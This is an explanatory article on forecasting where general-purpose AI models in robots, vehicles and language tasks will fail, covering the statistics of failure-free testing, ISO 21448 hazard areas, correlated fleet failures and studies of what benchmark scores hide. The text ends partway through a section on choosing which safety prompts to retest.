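# Forecasting where general-purpose AI models will fail in new safety-critical uses

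## What a failure forecast is and why new settings make it hard

A failure forecast predicts, before a machine goes into service, under what conditions and how often it will fail. Such forecasts matter more now that companies build robots and vehicles around general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The hope is that varied training will help a model work in settings outside its training data. Rahul Jain, who directs the USC Center for Autonomy and AI, described the idea in USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), but said only that such a model "may" generalise well.

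*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learned to pick objects off a table from more than 3,000 demonstrations. Under ordinary conditions, it succeeded in about 65% of attempts. When a person stood closer to the table than in any demonstration, the success rate barely changed. When the table height changed by a few centimetres, the rate fell to about 10%. Many people would have guessed the reverse, since the training objects had been in varied places on the table and a few centimetres of height seems like a similar variation.

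That arm had learned a single skill. A general-purpose model may use hundreds of skills in places its developers have never visited, and each can depend on some detail of the setting, as the arm's skill depended on table height.

### Basic terms

The collapse at the new height is close to a purely systematic error, one that recurs whenever a particular condition is present. The arm also missed about a third of its grasps at the usual height, and some of those misses were presumably random, meaning the same attempt a minute later might have worked. Systematic errors are more worrying because they repeat. If a car's software misreads a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, every car running that software is likely to misread the next such bus too.

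A slice is a subset of situations that share a describable feature, such as a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. A failure profile describes how often and how badly a system fails under each kind of condition it may encounter. A single success rate leaves out most of this information.

Operating conditions are the roads, weather, places, objects and tasks that a system has permission to handle. For cars, engineers write them down as an "operational design domain". *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) lists what normal conditions usually assume: clear road markings, no temporary construction sites, and other road users who obey the traffic rules. A forecast that holds under those assumptions gives little guidance about a street with roadworks. Distribution shift, a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in use,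 can occur even within the permitted conditions.

### How general-purpose models get into machines

In robotics, a policy is the part of the system that turns observations into actions. A vision-language-action model is a general-purpose model adapted to serve as the whole policy. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains that such a model takes in text, images and information about the robot, and outputs a series of movements. Google DeepMind announced one, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid running the model took loose metal brackets from bins and laid them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It succeeded 96% of the time in this pilot. The 4% of attempts that failed could follow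 very different patterns. If the failures fell at random, a worker could straighten the occasional tray, but if they all involved one type of bracket, the robot would hold up every car that needs it.

A general-purpose model can also interpret the scene for another controller. In the same robots, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a separate model, Gemini Embodied Reasoning, analyses the instruction and the camera video and plans the actions, while Gemini Robotics generates the movement commands. The arm can then move exactly as commanded but carry out a bad plan, and a filter that checks for collisions will not catch this failure. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife, where the danger lies in the context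 and a physical safety filter cannot infer it.

Developers also test policies in simulators built from general-purpose models. A world model is a generative model that predicts what the sensors would show next, given the actions taken, so a policy can drive or grasp in simulation. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar data (laser measurements of distance) as well as camera images. Its engineers can use plain-language requests to generate snow on a tropical street, a tornado or an elephant, events far too rare for the fleet to record in useful numbers. Although a mistake in the simulator injures nobody directly, it distorts the forecast that people may rely on when they decide to send out a car or a robot.

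### Three grades of forecast

Forecasts differ in how specific they are. The least demanding kind identifies conditions that will cause failure, such as a change in table height for a robot arm. The next kind ranks conditions, or competing systems, by risk. For the arm, changing the table height might rank as riskier than changing the lighting, and changing the lighting as riskier than having a bystander nearby. The most demanding kind gives an absolute failure rate, such as nine failures in every ten grasps at the new height.

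Different decisions need different grades of forecast. Majumdar and colleagues treat ranking and predicting absolute performance as separate problems. They point out that a ranking shows where to collect more training data, while absolute performance shows in which conditions the robot works acceptably. Deciding whether to let a machine near people at all requires an estimate of how often it will fail.

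Naming the conditions under which a model will fail is often the easy grade of forecast when testers already suspect those conditions, but someone has to think of them first. In the formal problem that Majumdar and colleagues set out, the testers choose the environmental factors, and the method then ranks those factors and predicts performance under each. The method therefore can't rank a factor that nobody thought of or predict performance under it.

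A forecast can rank conditions well by risk of failure and still get the failure rates very wrong. In a made-up example, a warehouse robot meets exactly one of four conditions on each run, and two methods forecast its failures per 1,000 runs.

| Condition | Share of runs | Actual failures per 1,000 | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle, good light | 70% | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Dim aisle | 20% | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
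| Wet floor | 8% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Person steps out from behind a shelf | 2% | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| All runs together | 100% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Forecast A puts the four conditions in the right order, so its Spearman rank correlation with the true failure rates is 1, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect match). But its failure rates are all ten times too low. Forecast B swaps the two safest conditions, which lowers its correlation to 0.8, but its rates are off by only about 3 failures per 1,000 on average, compared with 17 for Forecast A.

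The bottom row follows from a weighted sum, F = Σ w(c) × f(c), where w(c) is the share of runs under condition c and f(c) is the failure rate under that condition. A warehouse that makes 10,000 runs a month would see about 50 failures, but a manager who trusted Forecast A would expect five.

Something similar but less extreme happens with real methods. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran eight versions of a robot policy inside a video-generating model and compared the results with trials on physical robots. The simulator ranked the eight accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a comparable bias in one of the two world models it tests against a conventional simulator. That model followed the overall trend but misplaced several policies and scored the three best 12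 to 18 percentage points too low.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, so developers cannot assume that the forecasts are cautious. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world models overstated success because the generated video sometimes showed a completed grasp when the robot had missed. This kind of error is more dangerous in a safety test because it hides failures. No single correction factor would fix both kinds of simulator.

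A forecast can also get the success rate roughly right and be wrong about why a system fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) separates planning failures from execution failures, and finds that seven world models misjudged how often policies made each kind by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. A high rank correlation shows only that simulated scores preserve the ranking of policies. Researchers in this area recognise that they need more than this, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) examines whether simulated scores preserve the ranking, the success prediction and the "risk profile" that policies show in the real world.

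### Known and unknown scenarios

Automotive engineers have terms for the conditions missing from the testers' list. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that activates it a triggering condition. In one example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and slows the car on a highway. A conventional search for broken parts would find nothing. ISO adds that such hazards are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

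The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Area 1 holds known safe scenarios, Area 2 holds known hazardous ones, and Area 3 holds unknown hazardous ones. The remaining area holds unknown safe ones. The labels for Areas 2 and 3 appear in the chapter headings of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the standard.

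*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a dangerous scenario should move through these areas. When a simulation finds a layout in which the machine violates a safety limit, the layout moves from Area 3 to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 once engineers develop a remedy and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, but the scheme fits other machines well enough. The table height in the robot arm example was in Area 3 until the trial for anyone who expected the arm to cope with a different table.

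Failure forecasting mainly targets Area 3 because the usual remedies require developers to know of the hazard. Those remedies are modifying the system, restricting where it operates or handing control back to a driver. Developers cannot deliberately keep a car away from a situation that nobody has described.

Yet ISO still requires manufacturers to account for Area 3. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), tests must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets defined acceptance criteria, and monitoring must continue once the vehicles are in use. A criterion may be numerical, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. Developers may therefore have to state an absolute rate, the most demanding grade of forecast, for a group of scenarios they cannot identify.

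One response is to rely less on forecasts and catch failures as they happen. Kim and colleagues argue for separate monitoring and intervention layers on robots, partly because exhaustive testing in advance is infeasible when tasks and surroundings are open-ended. But a run-time detector uses current sensor readings, and it helps only if enough time remains to stop or do something safer. A company needs a forecast earlier, when it is choosing where to deploy a machine or which policy to install.

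Detectors have failure profiles too. ISO describes a driver-assistance system in which one triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path and another stops the cabin camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm follows when both conditions occur while the driver is not paying attention. Even with the camera, someone has to forecast how often this will happen.

### What a new setting takes away

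Insurers can price coverage for human drivers because they have data on many past crashes. ISO likewise suggests that traffic statistics can supply a reasonable target level of risk. A robot entering a new line of work has no such incident history, and even a large amount of data from other settings may not make up for that. Real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic safety failures, as Kim and colleagues note, so they represent the worst cases least well.

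Test data from the old setting is also no longer representative in a new one. Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a busier site where clear aisles make up 40% of runs and the other three conditions make up 20% each. Its failure rate under each condition stays the same, but its overall rate rises from 5 failures per 1,000 runs to almost 16. Forecast B would still be close to the truth if someone knew the new shares. Before deployment, those shares are often guesses, and the new site may add a fifth condition that the table doesn't cover.

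The size of the effect is hard to judge from a system's record elsewhere. Figure, a humanoid-robot company, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were not used in training. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Both versions had the same task-specific data, so an observer who inspected only that data could not have known which result to expect.

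The move from laboratory to factory went more smoothly for the Mercedes-Benz robots. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes them, said they lost very little performance after a few weeks of additional training, Infobae reports. A production line probably varies much less than 30 strangers' homes. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, says developers must choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to perform a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News. General-purpose models are sold on their breadth, so many of their uses fall on the less predictable side of that choice.

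With no incidents and no representative data, people fall back on intuition about what is difficult. That intuition comes largely from watching other people, and nobody has tested it against the new machine. A driving examiner, for example, reasonably assumes that a learner who manages a hard junction will manage an easier one. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if passing a critical test implies that it will pass less critical ones. They tested eight open autopilots for this and for a related kind of consistency, in which an autopilot that can complete a manoeuvre from one state can also complete it from every intermediate state. Most of the eight fell short, so testers of such systems still need to run the easier tests even after the system has passed a harder one.

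## Statistical theory: what averages and failure-free tests can show

The weighted sum from the warehouse example works for any machine and any way of dividing its work into slices. The average failure rate is R = Σ w × r, where w is a slice's share of cases and r is the failure rate within that slice. A test on randomly chosen cases estimates only R, which can be very low even when r is very high for one slice.

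Suppose a driving model fails half the time at stopped school buses with their lights flashing, and once in 10,000 cases everywhere else. School buses make up 0.1% of the test cases. Then

R = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006,

or 0.06%. The model succeeds 99.94% of the time, yet five out of six of its failures happen at a school bus.

A test of 1,000 cases would probably miss this. Each case has a 0.0005 chance of being a failure at a school bus, so the chance of seeing no such failure is (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or about 61%. More than a third of these tests would contain no school bus. A tester who did see one failure would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

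Now suppose the company uses the model for school runs, where stopped buses make up 5% of cases. The average failure rate becomes 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5%. This is roughly 42 times higher than before, although the model hasn't changed. If the model failed equally often in every slice, changing the mix of cases would not change the average.

Reliability engineers call the mix of demands that users place on a system its operational profile. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark cannot measure reliability when its mix of tasks differs from the operational profile. Their method weights each type of task by how often users request it and gives a range of failure rates instead of a single score.

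### The rule of three

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. A test of 1,000 cases with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that a machine with a higher failure rate would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that the machine's rate is below the limit also depends on what people knew before the test, so it need not be 95%.

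The driving model would pass a 1,000-case test without a failure about 55% of the time. The resulting bound of 0.3% would be correct for the original mix, since the true rate is 0.06%. On the school run, the true rate would be eight times the bound.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A robot that attempts one task a minute, day and night, would need about seven months. Even if its true failure rate were one in a million, ten times better than the claim, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in those trials. After one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the testers would need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

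Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The number of failures in a long test has a standard deviation of roughly its square root, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x, where x is the number of failures. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures. At one failure per 100,000 trials, that means 9.6 million trials, or 18 years for the same robot. Halving the error to 10% quadruples the time.

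### What breaks when the assumptions fail

The school run violated the assumption that test cases come from the same mix as real use. The formula can't detect this, because a failure-free test looks the same whether or not its cases were representative.

The rule also needs independent trials. Consecutive miles on one road in the same rain are nearly the same trial repeated. If 1,000 clean miles consist of 20 trips, and conditions barely change within each trip, the tester has closer to 20 trials than 1,000. With 20 trials, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, points out that independence is always an assumption, though a reasonable one when demands are rare and the system resets between them. For language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their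 method to tasks that each start in a new session, so it does not cover an agent that carries memory from one task to the next.

If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a long run of tests without failures can lower confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every test without a failure raises confidence in the claim. If the assessor allows some chance that failures cluster, and takes the most pessimistic view consistent with these beliefs, confidence rises at first and then falls. This is because a system with a small, steady failure rate would eventually fail during a long enough test,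 while a system with long good spells and long bad spells might not, so the second explanation fits better after enough tests without failures. The lack of failures may also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking software missed failures.

Salako and Zhao find an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults, such as some nuclear shutdown software. Clean tests never lower confidence in these systems, but confidence levels off. By their formula, an assessor who begins 70% sure that the software is perfect and sees a 10% chance of clustering can never become much more than 87% confident. They do not extend this exception to driverless cars, because these rely on machine learning, which is imperfect.

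Testers also have to notice every failure. If they catch only half, the true bound doubles to 6/n. They must set the length of the test in advance, too. A machine exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but if its maker can restart the test after each failure, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Finally, the system must stay the same. Developers want to fix any fault a test reveals, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time again. Developers of general-purpose models release new versions often, and with each release it is unclear how much of the old test record still applies.

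### Why testing runs out

Two papers in 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to the most demanding software of the time. Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement was less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and an aircraft has many such systems.

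In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single test copy would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce a first failure.

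Debugging can take too long to reach the target. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in failure rates from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

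Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-eleven chance of another 10,000. An even chance of a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours first.

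Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, far higher than one in a billion. Mathematical proofs also help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The two concluded that engineers should try to design systems so that nobody's safety depends on near-perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines, which already followed this approach, nobody could claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

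Kalra and Paddock, two RAND researchers, applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to establish with 95% confidence that they match or beat those rates.

| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
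|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first figure comes from the rule of three: 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Proving that the cars were just 5% better than people would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

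Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly" on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A regulator can look back and see that most airliner types have been safe, but must decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

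Strigini is right about the forecasting problem, but Jones's calculation matters when deciding whether to expand an existing service. A large fleet gathers evidence quickly by exposing the public to a death rate that is not yet known. Measuring that rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths.

Simulated miles are cheaper than road miles, and manufacturers often cite them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot provide enough evidence of safety, even with a very large number of simulated miles, because nobody has a simple and relevant measure of how much of real-world driving those miles cover.

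Testing can still support more modest claims. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which a warehouse robot might finish in a few days. Testing becomes harder when a single failure can do more harm, because people then demand a lower failure rate.

### Starting from prior evidence

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road, and they should be able to use that knowledge. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much road testing it could replace. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then assumes the least favourable set of detailed beliefs consistent with that statement.

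An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the car is either 100 times safer than a human driver or only just worse than one. The requirements differ because going from 90% to 95% confidence raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of only 2.1, while going from 10% to 95% raises them from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171.

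The saving therefore depends on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this figure could come from simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, since engineers can verify these by conventional means. That is reasonable for some dangers, but it would not help much with the robot that hands someone a knife, because no simple subsystem can recognise that hazard.

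Deaths during testing sharply increase the mileage needed. If 43 deaths occur, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers requires about 79 billion miles, even with the strong prior belief. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires 5 billion.

The same paper also considers moving a car to a new city. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. The second city can need more miles than the first because the claim there relies on a belief about how the two cities compare, which is weaker than the direct confidence in the car's design used for the first. The same calculation applies to a new software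 version, so a company that is only fairly sure an update is harmless would need just as much further testing.

Eighty per cent confidence would be generous for many new uses of general-purpose models. The table-height result in the first section makes 99% hard to justify for a robot arm moving to a different workshop.

### Cheaper ways to validate residual risk

Car makers still have to meet ISO 21448's criteria for unknown hazards, so researchers have looked for legitimate ways to reduce test driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews ten of them, using automatic emergency brakes as its example. It starts from another form of the rule of three, in which the required test distance is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of harm and α is the accepted chance of passing a bad system.

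One approach is to count dangerous behaviour, such as false braking, instead of the harm it causes. Most false braking injures nobody, because an injury requires a car close behind, a driver who reacts too late, and a severe enough collision. Suppose those three chances are 50%, 10% and 20%. Then one false braking event in 100 causes an injury. If the limit is one injury per 100 million kilometres, the system may brake falsely once per million kilometres, and the required failure-free test distance falls from 300 million kilometres to 3 million. The weakness of this approach is that these probabilities can depend on the system, because a car that drives itself continuously also influences which situations it gets into.

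Another approach is to estimate separately how often a triggering situation occurs and how often the system fails in it, which are w and r in the slice formula. Traffic recordings could show how often cars meet stopped school buses. Two hundred staged encounters on a test track would measure the 50% failure rate to within about 7 percentage points, whereas random testing would need 200,000 cases to include that many buses. If testers have a bound on each quantity with 97.5% confidence, they can multiply the bounds to get one on the product with at least 95% confidence. Importance sampling uses a similar idea in simulation, testing rare conditions more often and reweighting the results. These methods greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only for triggers that somebody has already identified.

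Changing the statistical method helps less. Sequential tests let testers check results as they arrive and stop early, which helps when failures occur. But at an α of 1%, the standard sequential test can require fewer failure-free miles than the ordinary test only if testers accept more than about a 92% chance of rejecting a satisfactory system. The review finds that all the approaches have gaps or serious weaknesses and that none can fully replace road testing. For driverless cars, *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) describes testing on selected scenarios as the dominant response to Kalra and Paddock's result.

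### Why copies fail together

A company usually installs the same model in all the robots it deploys, so they share its systematic errors. Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars each meet a new kind of roadworks sign one morning. If each car independently has a 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will, and usually between 4 and 16. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model misreads the sign in every car and a 99% chance that it misreads it in none. The expected number of failures is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. An emergency service could plan for about ten failures but might not cope with 1,000.

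Human drivers share some mistakes too, but they learned separately and differ in what they overlook. Copies of a model differ only in small ways, such as the camera angle or the car's exact position. If they share an error, every vehicle may need the same repair, which is why a single fault can lead to a fleet-wide recall.

Testing is also less informative, because 1,000 copies facing the same situation do not provide 1,000 independent trials. If the correlation between any two of their results is ρ, they provide about as much information about the average failure rate as 1,000/(1 + 999ρ) independent trials. With a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. A large fleet provides much better evidence when its vehicles meet different situations.

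Using a different model as a backup helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. Engineers hoped for a similar benefit when they had separate teams write programs to the same specification. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicted.

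Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built systems can fail together more often than independence would predict, even if the teams make no common mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose school buses make up one in 1,000 cases, and two models each fail at half of them and at one in 10,000 other cases. Suppose also that the models' failures are independent within each group. Multiplying their average failure rates suggests that both will fail about once in 2.8 million cases. But both fail at a quarter of school buses, or about once in 4,000 cases overall. Using the second model as a backup therefore reduces failures by more than half, but joint failures are about 700 times more common than the multiplication suggests. General-purpose models' failures may overlap even more if their developers trained them on overlapping data.

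### Frequency and severity

A failure rate counts all failures equally. Weighting each slice by a severity s turns the earlier formula into an expected harm, H = Σ w × r × s. Suppose one delivery robot stops needlessly on ten of every 10,000 trips, and another knocks someone over on one trip in 10,000. If knocking someone over is 10,000 times worse than stopping, the second robot has a tenth of the failures but causes 1,000 times as much expected harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

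Testing for crashes instead of deaths would cut the failure-free test distance needed from 275 million miles to 1.6 million, because crashes are about 174 times more common than deaths among human drivers. But inferring the death rate from crashes assumes that a machine's crashes are as deadly as a human's. A cautious driving model might avoid nearly all the minor bumps that people have in car parks and still fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road. Its crash record would then make it look much safer than it is.

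## Controlled tests of what benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a standard way of scoring them. The headline score is usually an average, so it can hide poor results on one kind of case, as the driving model's 99.94% did with school buses. To see how much benchmark scores hide, researchers compare models with nearly equal scores and then change the conditions. If the score captured everything that mattered, the models would still perform alike.

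### Two early experiments

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training images. The 50 resulting models averaged about 76% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

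The team called the cause underspecification. Many solutions do equally well on the training data and the standard test, and which one a copy learns depends on chance. A developer who sees only the standard score cannot tell which copies handle pixelation well.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied how model performance varies among patients who share a medical label. One model looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. But many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, a tube inserted as treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for patients without a drain. The model was therefore worse at detecting collapsed lungs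 in untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The dataset had no label for drains, so someone with medical training had to add one before anyone could measure this gap.

Both experiments used models built for one job. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found similar gaps in general-purpose models, and some also measured how much the headline score reveals.

### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, tested whether language models answer correctly when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each benchmark question with a different sentence structure or tone. The researchers discarded near-copies, and two other models checked that the remaining versions kept the original meaning. Human annotators agreed with this check on 97–98% of the 1,072 pairs they examined. The researchers kept only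 questions with at least five valid wordings and ran about 20 models on each of six benchmarks, which covered facts, mathematics, general knowledge and software tool use.

One study defines a question's accessibility, A, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the spread of these values over a benchmark. The model's reliable share is the proportion of questions it answered correctly in every wording tested (A = 1). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of each other, but their reliable shares differed by up to 11.1 points.

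Two hypothetical models can each answer 80% of randomly worded questions correctly and still suit different uses. The first gets 80% of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. The second gets every question right in 80% of its wordings. If A is the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly, the chance that it gets k independently chosen wordings all right is the average of A^k across questions, and the chance that it gets at least one right is the average of 1 − (1 − A)^k. With five wordings, the first model scores 80% on both measures, while the second has a 33% chance of getting all five right and a 99.97% chance of getting at least one right. The second is the better choice if somebody checks each answer and can ask again, while the first is better for a machine that acts on whatever answer it gets.

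Real models show this trade-off too, usually in a milder form. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In about half of these pairs, the model that scored higher on "at least one right out of five" scored lower on "all five right". Most of these reversals were small, and only eight pairs had statistically clear gaps of more than two points in both directions.

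Language models generate text partly at random, so some of the variation in their answers might have nothing to do with how a question is worded. To check, the researchers compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. On one set of factual questions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording produced more variation than repetition in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

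The study also bears on whether old test results still apply after an update. Switching on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, by only 3 points on average. But accessibility rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%, and the reliable share dropped by 10.9 points. The 8B version gained 6.2 points of accuracy but lost 4.4 points of reliable share, so a company that compared its two modes on accuracy alone would have chosen the less reliable one.

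### Asking the same question many times

The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the chance that a single sample from the model, given a fixed input, shows that behaviour. If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe answer, five samples will all be safe about 90% of the time, and 150 samples only about 5% of the time.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, first three times and then 20 to 100 times each. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed. Broadwater concluded that short tests underestimate the overall failure rate.

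The follow-up study does not support that second conclusion. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through two small models, five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time with five tries per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five tries per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, and using thousands of prompts makes it precise, but five tries miss many of the prompts that only occasionally draw an unsafe answer.

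In the short test, 4,923 prompts drew no unsafe answers in five tries. Trying each of them 150 times would take about 740,000 answers, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which ones to retest. They described each prompt by features of its text and a numerical representation of its meaning. A program that combines many small decision trees then learned from the five-try results which kinds of prompt tend to draw unsafe answers. It scored each prompt without having trained on any other prompt with the same intent.

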